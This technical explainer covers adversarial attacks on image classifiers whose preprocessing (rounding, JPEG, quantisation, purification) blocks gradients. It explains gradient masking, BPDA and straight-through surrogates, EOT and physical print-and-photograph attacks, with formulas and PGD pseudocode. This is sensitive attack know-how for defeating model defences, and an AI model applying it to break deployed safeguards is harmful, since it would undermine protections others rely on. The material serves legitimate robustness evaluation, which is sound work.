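# Gradient approximation in attacks on models with non-differentiable preprocessing or feature extraction

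## Finding the hard step that blocks the gradient

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it for images as one that is close to the original by some measure of distance but that the model assigns to a class other than the true one. Engineers measure a model's robustness by building such inputs and calculating the share that the model still classifies correctly. This share, called the robust accuracy, is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack may lower it.

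The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits how much an attacker can change the input. It usually caps the change to any one pixel or audio sample. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) note in *Feature Squeezing* that an attacker under this kind of cap can still alter every pixel by the full amount. With pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a common budget is 8/255, about 0.031, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file.

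A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers to adjust, which is a lot to search by trial and error. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) estimates that search without derivatives is practical up to roughly ten dimensions, while search with them can handle millions or billions. That estimate is too pessimistic for this field, where attacks without derivatives sometimes succeed, but they need many queries to the model. Most attackers therefore use the gradient of the model's loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it.

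The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\alpha$ the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel's value increases. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel with a non-zero entry moves by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the budget allows, and $\Pi$ brings the image back within that budget after each step. A single step of size ε is the fast gradient sign method, an older attack. Mądry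 and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around single test images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. These attacks all depend on the gradient showing how to change the image to raise the loss.

### How one zero removes the whole gradient

The derivative of a function $f$ at a point $w$ is the limit of $(f(w+\delta)-f(w))/\delta$ as $\delta$ shrinks to zero. A model with preprocessing is a chain of such functions: stage 1 turns the input $x$ into $s_1$, stage 2 turns $s_1$ into $s_2$, and so on to $s_n$, from which the loss $\ell$ follows. The chain rule gives the gradient at the input as a product:

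$$\nabla_x L = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_n^\top\, \nabla_{s_n}\ell$$

Each $J_i$ is a Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output of stage $i$ with respect to every input. Software evaluates the product from the right, starting at the loss and working back to the input, so this is called the backward pass. If any $J_i$ is all zeros, the product is zero, whatever the other factors are.

When the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so PGD leaves the input unchanged ($x^{t+1}=x^t$) at every step. A run from a random starting point then measures only the model's accuracy under random noise. That accuracy is often high and can be mistaken for robustness. This is gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients don't help the attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an example, a compression-based defence that withstood attacks using its own gradients but collapsed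 once the attackers used substitute gradients.

*SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding, comparisons and indexing among the operations for which JAX and PyTorch, the two main libraries for computing derivatives, give zero gradients. Calling the rounding function raises no error in either library. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by zero at that step and otherwise runs as usual.

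### The common hard steps

A hard step is any operation whose output jumps between fixed values, so that its derivative is zero or undefined. Rounding to $k$ levels is the simplest:

$$T_k(x) = \frac{\lfloor (k-1)x + 0.5 \rfloor}{k-1}$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$, the floor, drops the fractional part. Xu and colleagues use this to cut the number of brightness levels in an image, multiplying by $2^i-1$ for $i$ bits, rounding, and dividing back.

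With three bits, there are eight levels and $T(x) = \lfloor 7x+0.5 \rfloor/7$. For a pixel at $x=0.40$, $7x+0.5$ is 3.3 and the output is 3/7. Adding the whole budget of 8/255 raises the pixel to 0.431 and $7x+0.5$ to 3.52, so the output is still 3/7. A pixel at $x=0.48$ also starts at 3/7, since $7x+0.5$ is 3.86, but the same addition raises the pixel to 0.511 and $7x+0.5$ to 4.08, so the output jumps to 4/7. That jump is about 36/255, more than four times the attacker's change.

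The derivative is zero at both pixels. At 0.48, any $\delta$ smaller than 0.02 leaves the output unchanged, so the ratio in the definition is zero and so is its limit. At $x=0.5$, where the output jumps, the ratio grows without bound from one side and the derivative does not exist. The attacker therefore has no gradient to help find small perturbations that change the output, even though many pixels may be close enough to a jump for such perturbations to exist. If pixel values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 44% of them would lie within 8/255 of one of the seven jumps.

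Designers include rounding as a defence because it erases perturbations that an attacker built without accounting for it. Xu and colleagues found that rounding to four bits raised accuracy on a set of adversarial ImageNet photographs from 2.78% to 52.11% when the attacker didn't know about the rounding. They also describe how an attacker who does know can exploit one-bit rounding. An image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51 looks plain grey to a person, but the attacker can choose between those values at each pixel so that the image rounds to any black-and-white picture.

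Nearest-codeword choice does for vectors what rounding does for single numbers. A quantiser holds a codebook, a fixed list of vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$ called codewords, and replaces its input $z$ with the closest one:

$$q(z) = e_k,\quad k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j\rVert_2$$

van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built an image model around this lookup and state that it has no real gradient. Every codeword owns a region of space, and the output is constant throughout the region. Their ImageNet model turned a picture into a 32 by 32 grid of choices among 512 codewords, which makes 1,024 hard choices between the pixels and whatever comes after.

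The sign function, $+1$ for $x \ge 0$ and $-1$ otherwise, can appear deep inside a network as well as in front of it. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) applied it to the weights and hidden activations of whole networks to save memory and arithmetic. They point out that the exact gradient with respect to the function's input is zero, even if the network picks $+1$ or $-1$ at random with probabilities that depend on $x$.

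Counting points in cells is common in systems that read laser scans. The Baidu Apollo driving platform, as Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe it, drops each scanned point into a ground cell by flooring its horizontal coordinates $u$ and $v$. The count for cell $(a,b)$ is

$$N_{a,b} = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[\lfloor u_i\rfloor = a \ \text{and}\ \lfloor v_i\rfloor = b\right]$$

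where the bracket is worth 1 when both equalities hold and 0 otherwise. Moving a point within its cell changes no count. Moving it a hair across a border lowers one count and raises another.

### Obfuscated gradients and what the attacker knows

When a defence's own design causes the masking, Athalye and colleagues speak of obfuscated gradients, and they distinguish three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or an unstable calculation. This category includes everything in the previous part of this section, as well as thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel with a row of comparisons, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues also include defences made of differentiable operations if following the gradient fails to maximise the loss overall.

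Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices at test time, such as rescaling each image by a random factor. The gradient for one draw can be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore draws several random transformations at each attack step, computes the gradient through each, and moves along the average. With ten draws per step, Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to 0% on a network that randomly switches off neurons, at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

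Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a loop, feeding the output of one network evaluation into the next, because the chain rule then multiplies one Jacobian per pass. If the gradient starts at 1 and each pass halves it, after 150 passes it is too small for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic to store and becomes zero. If each pass doubles it, it overflows after 128 passes.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients: three on shattered gradients, two on stochastic gradients, and two on gradients obfuscated by loops. Their attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially.

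A "fully informed" attacker usually means a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture, its weights and every detail of the defence. If the defence is random, the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the values that the next run will draw. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attacker as one who can only observe outputs. Evaluators mostly test robustness in the white-box setting with an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Athalye and colleagues add that limiting the attacker's computing time is not meaningful, because a defence does not become more robust just by taking ten times as long to attack.

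### Marking the pipeline

The evaluator first writes the whole system as a chain of stages and marks each one as differentiable, hard, random or iterative. A differentiable stage needs no change at first. A hard stage needs a differentiable substitute, which can be used on the backward pass only (BPDA). A random stage needs EOT. An iterative stage needs either a change of variables that avoids differentiating the loop or a single substitute for the whole loop. A stage can fall into two categories and need both remedies. For example, Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with BPDA against a defence that drops random pixels and fills them in again with a non-differentiable routine.

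*MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026), a defence for vision transformers, is a good exercise in finding the hard step. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token. Some of them save computation by discarding unimportant tokens, and an attack called DeSparsify uses PGD to make them keep more. The attacker wants to slow the model down rather than make it mislabel the image, but still needs the gradient. MOAT applies three transformations to the image before it reaches the model.

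| Stage | Operation | Mark | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resize | Interpolates at a scale drawn between 0.9 and 1.1, then crops or pads | Random; differentiable for any one scale | EOT |
| Median filter | Replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood | Differentiable almost everywhere, but sparse | None at first |
| JPEG frequency transform | Weighted sums of pixels | Differentiable | None |
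| JPEG quantisation | round(x/Δ) · Δ, with step size Δ | Hard | Substitute |
| Transformer, up to the token scores | Attention and matrix products | Differentiable | None |
| Token sampling | Keeps or discards whole tokens | Hard | Take the loss from the scores |

Paulus and colleagues group the median with operations that have zero gradients. For a median filter with a nine-pixel window, this is right for eight of the pixels, but the pixel whose value the filter passes on has a derivative of one. An attacker can start with this gradient and replace it later if progress stalls.

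On the larger of two models, DeSparsify raised the computation per image from 3.12 to 3.98 billion operations, and MOAT reduced it to 3.26. Those figures are for an attacker who is stated to know the model and its pruning rule. Goyal and colleagues argue that the random resize and JPEG rounding would make the attack harder and more computationally demanding for an attacker who also knows the preprocessing, but they do not measure this. Athalye and colleagues broke random rescaling and JPEG compression in 2018, in separate defences and on classifiers, so there is little reason to expect the resize and JPEG steps to stop such an attacker.

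An attack can avoid a hard step by computing its loss from values that come before it, as the last row of the table shows. The number of tokens kept is an integer and has no useful derivative, so DeSparsify computes its loss from the importance scores the model uses to sample tokens. The loss pushes these scores towards being equal, which makes the model keep as many tokens as possible. In ordinary classifiers, the predicted label is a hard choice of the highest score, and PGD computes its loss from the scores instead. Cao and colleagues did the same with Apollo, whose final stage applies fixed thresholds (for example, a cell counts towards an object only if its score exceeds 0.5). They computed the loss from the neural network's output, before the thresholds, so they had to work around only the earlier hard steps, the laser scan and the cell features.

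To check the marks, the evaluator can run one backward pass and print the size of the gradient at each stage boundary, from the loss back to the input. In a simple chain, the first stage in this backward order to return exact zeros for every input tried is the one to replace. The evaluator then has to repeat the check, because there may be another hard step closer to the input. In a branching pipeline, the input may also reach the model by a route around the hard step. The gradient at the input is then nonzero but omits the hard step's contribution, so the evaluator has to check each branch separately.

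## Replacing the hard step on the backward pass only

Evaluators can leave a hard step in place when they run the model and use the derivative of another function, called the surrogate, when they compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues named this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

### The identity as surrogate

Many defences put a preprocessor $g$ in front of an ordinary classifier $f$, so that the defended model computes $f(g(x))$. Designers want ordinary images to keep their labels, so $g(x)$ usually looks much like $x$. Athalye and colleagues therefore treat the derivative of $g$ as if $g$ were the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

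$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker preprocesses the current image, computes the gradient of the undefended classifier at the processed image, and applies that gradient to the unprocessed image. The attacker never differentiates $g$, which can be a compiled JPEG encoder or any other program that takes an image and returns one of the same size. This special case of BPDA is the straight-through estimator.

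Even when $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the two functions can have very different derivatives. Rounding to eight levels moves a pixel by at most 1/14, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, while the identity's is one. Closeness therefore does not prove that the approximation is good, and a different justification follows the algorithm.

### The general algorithm

Not every hard step returns something that resembles its input. For the general case, the attacker picks any differentiable surrogate $s$ with $s(x)\approx g(x)$ and computes

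$$d = J_s(x)^\top\, \nabla_u \ell(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

where $J_s$ is the surrogate's Jacobian and $\ell(u)$ is the loss when the rest of the model receives $u$. The right-hand factor comes from the real output $g(x)$, and only the left-hand factor comes from the surrogate. Inside PGD, the procedure looks like this:

```
x = x0 + random noise within the budget
repeat for the chosen number of steps:
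    u = g(x)                        # the real hard step
    v = gradient of loss(f(u), y) with respect to u
    d = transpose(J_s(x)) * v       # for the identity, d = v
    x = x + alpha * sign(d)
    x = clip(x, x0 - eps, x0 + eps), then clip(x, 0, 1)
    if f(g(x)) gives a wrong label: return x
return x
```

In an automatic differentiation library, this replacement takes one line of code. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) uses a stop-gradient operation, which passes a value forwards but treats it as a constant on the backward pass. The attacker replaces `g(x)` with `s(x) + stop_gradient(g(x) - s(x))`. The two copies of `s(x)` cancel on the forward pass, leaving the real output, and only the first copy contributes a gradient on the backward pass. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) provides a PyTorch wrapper for the same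 replacement. The user supplies the defence and either a surrogate function or its derivative.

### A worked example with eight-level rounding

Take an image of two pixels, $x=(0.40,\ 0.48)$, and the three-bit rounding of the previous section, $T(x)=\lfloor 7x+0.5\rfloor/7$. Suppose that the classifier behind it computes a margin

$$m(u) = 0.1 + 2u_1 - 2u_2$$

and gives the correct label when $m$ is positive. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, the budget 8/255 and the step size 2/255.

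Both pixels round to 3/7, so the margin is 0.1 and the loss is 0.644. The gradient with respect to the rounded pixels is $(-0.95,\ 0.95)$. The true derivative of the rounding would multiply both entries by zero. Using the identity as the surrogate leaves them unchanged, so PGD lowers the first pixel and raises the second.

| Step | Pixels | After rounding | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400, 0.480 | 3/7, 3/7 | 0.100 | 0.644 |
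| 1 | 0.392, 0.488 | 3/7, 3/7 | 0.100 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 0.384, 0.496 | 3/7, 3/7 | 0.100 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.376, 0.504 | 3/7, 4/7 | −0.186 | 0.790 |

The third step moves the second pixel past the jump at 0.5, and the label becomes wrong after a change of 6/255. The loss stayed flat during the first two steps, so an attacker who stopped there would have missed this adversarial example.

The gradient in this example is crude. The predicted increase in loss over three steps is about 0.045, but the actual increase is 0.146. The gradient also gives the two pixels equal weight, although the first cannot reach its nearest lower jump, at 0.357, within the budget. The attack works because the gradient's direction is right for the second pixel.

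### Where the idea came from

The identity trick is older than adversarial examples. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, named it the straight-through estimator and credited it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted to train networks containing neurons that randomly output 0 or 1, with probabilities that depend on their input. The estimator passes the gradient with respect to a neuron's output to its input unchanged.

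Bengio and colleagues call the straight-through estimator clearly biased, meaning that its average differs from the true gradient. They say it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but that this is not guaranteed once the gradient passes through more hidden layers. They also derived an unbiased estimator and compared the two on handwritten digits, in a network where 2,000 such neurons switched other units on and off. The straight-through estimator reached a test error of 1.39%, against 1.89% for the unbiased one, which needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the switching neurons.

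Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, trace the straight-through estimator further back, to the perceptron algorithm of the 1950s, which also ignored the derivative of a hard threshold. They describe BPDA as similar in spirit to the estimator. The term "straight-through estimator" has since become ambiguous. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some researchers use it for the constant derivative of one and others for an estimator derived from a probabilistic model of the neuron. Researchers who study attacks nearly always mean the constant derivative.

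### Why an inexact gradient can be enough

If a loss $L$ is smooth, a small step $\alpha$ in direction $d$ changes it by about

$$L(x+\alpha d) - L(x) \approx \alpha\,\langle \nabla L(x),\, d\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Any direction whose inner product with the gradient is positive therefore raises the loss if the step is small enough. Moving in a direction 80 degrees away from the gradient still raises the loss about 17% as much per unit of distance as moving along the gradient. The attacker needs more steps to make up for the error, which fits Athalye and colleagues' remark that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients. They ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations.

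PGD uses only the signs of the approximate gradient, so the step raises the loss if the pixels with the right sign account for more of the true gradient's total absolute size than the pixels with the wrong sign. Errors in magnitude do no harm unless they change a sign.

With a hard step in the model, $\nabla L$ is zero, so its inner product with every direction is also zero. The attacker needs another gradient to compare with, and the natural choice is the gradient of $L$ after averaging it over a neighbourhood of $x$ that is small but wide enough to include some jumps. This average changes as $x$ moves, and its gradient points towards images where more pixels have jumped in the direction that raises the loss.

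For rounding, the identity is a good guess at this averaged behaviour. An eight-level staircase rises by 1/7 over every interval of length 1/7, so its average slope is one. Suppose an attacker raises every pixel value by 8/255 and the values are evenly spread. About 22% of them, or 33,000 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, cross a jump and move by 36/255. The rest do not move. The average movement is 8/255, as it would be without rounding. If a value's distance from its nearest jump is unrelated to its gradient, the jumps and the zero movements average out over the image.

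This argument assumes that the classifier responds roughly in proportion to a change of 36/255 in a pixel, and it hardly applies to an image with few relevant pixels. It also requires the preprocessor's output to rise with its input. If a preprocessor inverted the image, with $g(x)=1-x$, the identity would give the gradient the wrong sign at every pixel, and the attack would lower the loss.

Yin and colleagues prove a version of the inner-product condition for training. Their network has one layer of weights $w$, a hard threshold, and a second layer of weights $v$, and it tries to reproduce the outputs of a network of the same form with weights $w^*$ and $v^*$. For a single training example, the loss is flat in $w$ almost everywhere. Averaged over random Gaussian inputs, it becomes smooth, because a small change in $w$ flips the threshold for a small share of the inputs. With the identity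 as surrogate, the inner product between the average approximate gradient $g_{\mathrm{id}}$ and the true gradient of the averaged loss $F$ is

$$\left\langle \mathbb{E}[g_{\mathrm{id}}],\ \frac{\partial F}{\partial w} \right\rangle = \frac{\sin\theta}{(\sqrt{2\pi})^3\,\lVert w\rVert}\,(v^\top v^*)^2 \ \ge 0$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $w^*$. So the identity never points the wrong way on average in this model. Yin and colleagues nevertheless call it a poor choice for training. For a training step of size $\eta$ along an approximate gradient $\tilde g$, the standard bound is

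$$F(w-\eta \tilde g) \le F(w) - \eta\,\langle \tilde g, \nabla F\rangle + \tfrac{K}{2}\,\eta^2\,\lVert \tilde g\rVert^2$$

where $K$ limits how quickly the true gradient can change. The last term is the cost of taking a step of finite length. Near some local minima the inner product shrinks to zero while the identity's gradient keeps its size, so the cost wins and training moves away again. Yin and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen with the ReLU as surrogate, which passes positive values and zeroes negative ones, or with a clipped ReLU, which also stops rising at 1.

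On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained a 20-layer network with four-bit activations. Accuracy was 54.16% with the identity, 86.59% with the ReLU and 91.24% with the clipped ReLU. When they started from the good solutions and continued training with the identity at a tiny learning rate, the loss rose within 20 passes through the data. *Learning Quantized Neural Nets by Coarse Gradient Method for Non-linear Classification* (2020) extended the theory to general quantised activations. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) reported that using the identity in a hidden layer kept test accuracy below roughly 93%, while a better-matched estimator in that layer raised it above 98%.

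These results do not transfer directly to attacks. Yin and colleagues' proof relies on averaging over many inputs, whereas an attacker has one image and must rely on averaging over pixels and steps. No theorem of this kind guarantees that BPDA will succeed against a given defence.

The failure they found matters less to an attacker, however, because an attack can stop as soon as the image crosses a decision boundary, whereas training has to settle at a good solution. Projection onto the perturbation budget also keeps the image from drifting far. Attackers often face a single hard step in front of an otherwise differentiable model, which resembles Bengio and colleagues' single-layer case. Attacking a network with a sign function in every layer is closer to the training problem, so the clipped surrogate is probably the better starting point there.

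### Why the real step stays in the forward pass

In the worked example, an attacker who used the identity in both passes would be attacking $f$ alone, without the defence. They would compute the margin at the unrounded pixels as $0.1+0.80-0.96=-0.06$ and conclude that the attack had succeeded before changing anything, although the defended model still gives the correct label. Rounding and JPEG compression often withstand this uninformed attack.

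A closer surrogate reduces this error but does not remove it. The attacker still optimises against a model that differs from the target, and the resulting image may rely on values that the real step never produces. If the real step stays in the forward pass, the classifier's gradient is always taken at an image the classifier would really receive. The loss and the success check are also accurate, so later updates can correct mistakes in the direction of earlier ones.

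Athalye and colleagues also tried replacing the hard step in both passes. This attack was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a defence that cleans images with a generative model, and many times less effective against thermometer encoding than replacing the step on the backward pass only. They note that BPDA can also help with networks that are already differentiable, if a surrogate's gradient is more useful than the exact one.

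### The defences of 2018

The study that introduced BPDA is still its best-known demonstration. The nine defences in the previous section came from ICLR 2018, and none had a mathematical proof of robustness. BPDA defeated thermometer encoding, and the table gives the results for the other eight. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
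| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.05 or 0.005, root mean square (see below) | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005, root mean square | BPDA | 55% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | High-confidence examples that ignore the detector | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | EOT | 0% |
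| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 per pixel | EOT | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | Iterative gradient attack | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 per pixel | Iterative gradient attack | 15% |

The last two defences train the classifier on adversarial examples and do not rely on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for them.

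The input transformations were cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, and two methods that rebuild the image. One drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly, and the other replaces patches with patches from clean images. The designers had reported more than 60% accuracy for the strongest versions. Athalye and colleagues used the identity function as the surrogate for bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and combined BPDA with EOT for the two rebuilding methods. Accuracy fell to 0%, and they could make the classifier output any class they chose. They give the perturbation budget as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in the text but 0.005 in the summary table, so anyone comparing a new attack with this result should check the code.

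*DRIFT* (2025) tested JPEG compression as a defence for four image classifiers, two of them vision transformers, and found that all four had 0% robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one nearby. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and dismissed attacks through the whole system, because differentiating through the long generation process took a lot of computation and the gradients vanished. BPDA skips that process on the backward pass. It reduced accuracy to 9%, on a classifier that scored 95% on clean images. BPDA is well suited to this defence because PixelDefend looks for its cleaned image within a small distance of the input, which keeps $g(x)$ close to $x$.

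Evaluators still test defences of this type in the same way. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which presents a defence that cleans images by iterative optimisation, replaces the whole cleaning process with the identity on the backward pass, and runs the attack for 20 and for 200 steps because the gradient is only approximate. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies the identity with EOT to audio, at a budget of 0.005 per sample. The identity takes little compute on the backward pass, but every attack step still runs the full defence forwards once for each EOT draw. Because of this computation, the audio paper's adaptive test omits one competing method that needs three diffusion passes per evaluation.

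### Why Defense-GAN resisted

BPDA had its weakest result against Defense-GAN, where it succeeded on 45% of images. This defence trains a generator $G$ that turns a short vector $z$, the latent code, into an image of a digit. To classify $x$, it searches for the code $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, then classifies $G(z)$ instead. The search uses many steps of gradient descent from several random starting points.

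Athalye and colleagues first looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own images. They found them for every digit they tried, with an average change of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, and the defence would have 0% accuracy. The real search is imperfect and moves the image to a different point, which often removes the adversarial effect. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA on the real search, which left accuracy at 55%. The identity is probably a poor surrogate here because the search's errors can be as large as the attacker's changes, so a small change to a pixel in $x$ may not produce a similar change in the output.

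The remaining 55% was not robustness. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, reduced it to 3% in a later version of their paper, with the same budget and settings, and to 5% with the settings that Defense-GAN's designers recommended. They did not approximate the search's derivative at all. Their attack looks for a code whose image is close to $x$ and stays adversarial under random displacements:

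$$\hat z = \arg\max_z\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(C\left(G(z) + \frac{\sigma\tau}{\lVert\tau\rVert}\right),\, y\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\lVert G(z)-x\rVert}{784} \le 0.0051$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that grows as a wrong class overtakes the correct one, $\tau$ random noise, $\sigma$ the size of the displacement and 784 the number of pixels. The generator and classifier are differentiable, so the attack can compute exact gradients. Averaging over displacements favours images that remain adversarial under the kind of movement that had made the earlier examples fail.

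### Smooth surrogates for rounding

The identity ignores where the jumps are. For rounding it is easy to write a surrogate that takes them into account, and Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, did this before BPDA had a name. JPEG compression converts each 8 by 8 block of pixels into 64 frequency coefficients, divides each coefficient by a step size, and rounds. Shin and Song replaced the rounding, written $\lfloor x\rceil$, with

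$$\lfloor x\rceil_{\text{approx}} = \lfloor x\rceil + (x-\lfloor x\rceil)^3$$

The result differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, which occurs halfway between two integers. Its derivative is $3(x-\lfloor x\rceil)^2$, which rises from 0 at an integer to 0.75 at the halfway point, so the gradient is largest for coefficients close to a jump. For example, a high-frequency coefficient of 3 with a step size of 40 gives a ratio of 0.075, which rounds to zero, and the derivative there is only 0.017. This small derivative reflects the fact that rounding will remove small changes at this frequency. Coefficients exactly on integers receive no gradient, which can be a drawback for an image already compressed with JPEG at the same quality.

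Shin and Song used the surrogate in both passes, then tested the resulting images on a real JPEG encoder. They attacked an ImageNet classifier with ten gradient steps at a budget of 1/255. Against JPEG at quality 25 out of 100, an attack that ignored the compression left accuracy at 52.0%, while theirs reduced it to 12.9%. So a surrogate can work in both passes if it is close enough to the real step, although Athalye and colleagues found the opposite for two other defences.

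However, images built for one JPEG quality worked less well at other settings. Those built for quality 25 left accuracy at 51.8% when the defence used quality 75, and at 62.2% with no compression. Shin and Song therefore combined gradients from four versions of the model, three with different quality levels and one without JPEG, giving more weight to the versions that the image fooled least. At a budget of 3/255, the resulting images reduced accuracy to between 1.0% and 10.6% across all four settings.

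Later authors compared and refined such formulas. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, a 2023 paper on images that survive uploading, measured the cubic formula against a Fourier series on 1,000 ImageNet images and found a lower error for the cubic at every JPEG quality. The cubic still jumps by 0.75 at each halfway point, though, and its slope accounts for only a quarter of the staircase's rise. *Universally Quantized Neural Compression* (2020) gives a version with no jumps:

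$$s_a(y) = \lfloor y\rfloor + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\tanh(a r)}{\tanh(a/2)} + \frac{1}{2}, \qquad r = y-\lfloor y\rfloor-\tfrac{1}{2}$$

As $a$ approaches zero, this becomes the identity, and as $a$ grows, it approaches true rounding. *Smooth Approximations of the Rounding Function* (2025) builds a similar curve from differences of sigmoids.

JPEG has other hard operations besides rounding the coefficients. In *Differentiable JPEG*, Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024) found that earlier differentiable versions, including Shin and Song's, left out steps such as rounding the table of step sizes and clipping the output to valid pixel values. Including these steps brought the output an average of 3.47 decibels closer to real JPEG than the best previous version, which means less than half the squared error. The gain reached 9.51 decibels for strong compression. The omissions matter most when the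 surrogate runs in the forward pass, and they also offer a straight-through version that avoids this problem.

A common recommendation is to replace only the hard operation and differentiate everything around it exactly. *DIGN* (2026) does this when testing its own defence, treating a filter as the identity on the backward pass and using exact gradients for the other added component. For JPEG, replacing only the rounding can have the same effect on the gradient as replacing the whole of JPEG. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a method for protecting photographs against use in deepfakes, applies the identity to the rounding alone and reports a non-zero gradient at 100% of pixels, compared with 0% for standard JPEG. In its pipeline, the backward pass divides by each step size and multiplies by it again, and every other transformation is cancelled by its inverse, so the whole of JPEG is treated as the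 identity. Unlike the gradient from Shin and Song's cubic, this gradient carries no information about which frequencies the compression removes, and the attack gets that information only from the real forward pass.

When neither the identity nor a hand-written formula is close enough, an attacker can train a network as the surrogate, as *Keep It Real* did for learned image compression.

### Printers, cameras and renderers

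The same method works when the hard step is a physical process for which the attacker has no derivative, such as printing an image and photographing it. Xu, Szyller and colleagues printed the image at every attack step, photographed the print, cropped the photograph and passed it to the classifier. They then applied the classifier's gradient to the digital image as if printing and photographing had changed nothing.

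They justify this by arguing that brightening a pixel in the file brightens the matching pixel in the photograph, so the sign of the gradient should be right even if its size is wrong, and PGD uses only the sign. Their claim that the sign is "always accurate" is too strong, because printing spreads ink between neighbouring pixels, and if the crop is off by a pixel, the gradient is applied to the wrong pixels. They themselves name misalignment as one likely reason the physical attack remained weaker than a digital one.

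The experiment used six ImageNet photographs on a single sheet, a laser printer and a hand-held phone, and required 113 printouts. The classifier recognised five of the six unmodified prints. Ordinary PGD at a budget of 4/255 fooled the classifier on every digital file, but it still recognised three of the images once they were printed. When the attack used the identity surrogate, the classifier recognised none of the prints at 4/255 and two at 2/255. Six images are too few for a reliable success rate, but the same pattern held at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. The images made with the surrogate were less effective as digital files, with three of six recognised at 4/255, because the attack had optimised them for the printed version.

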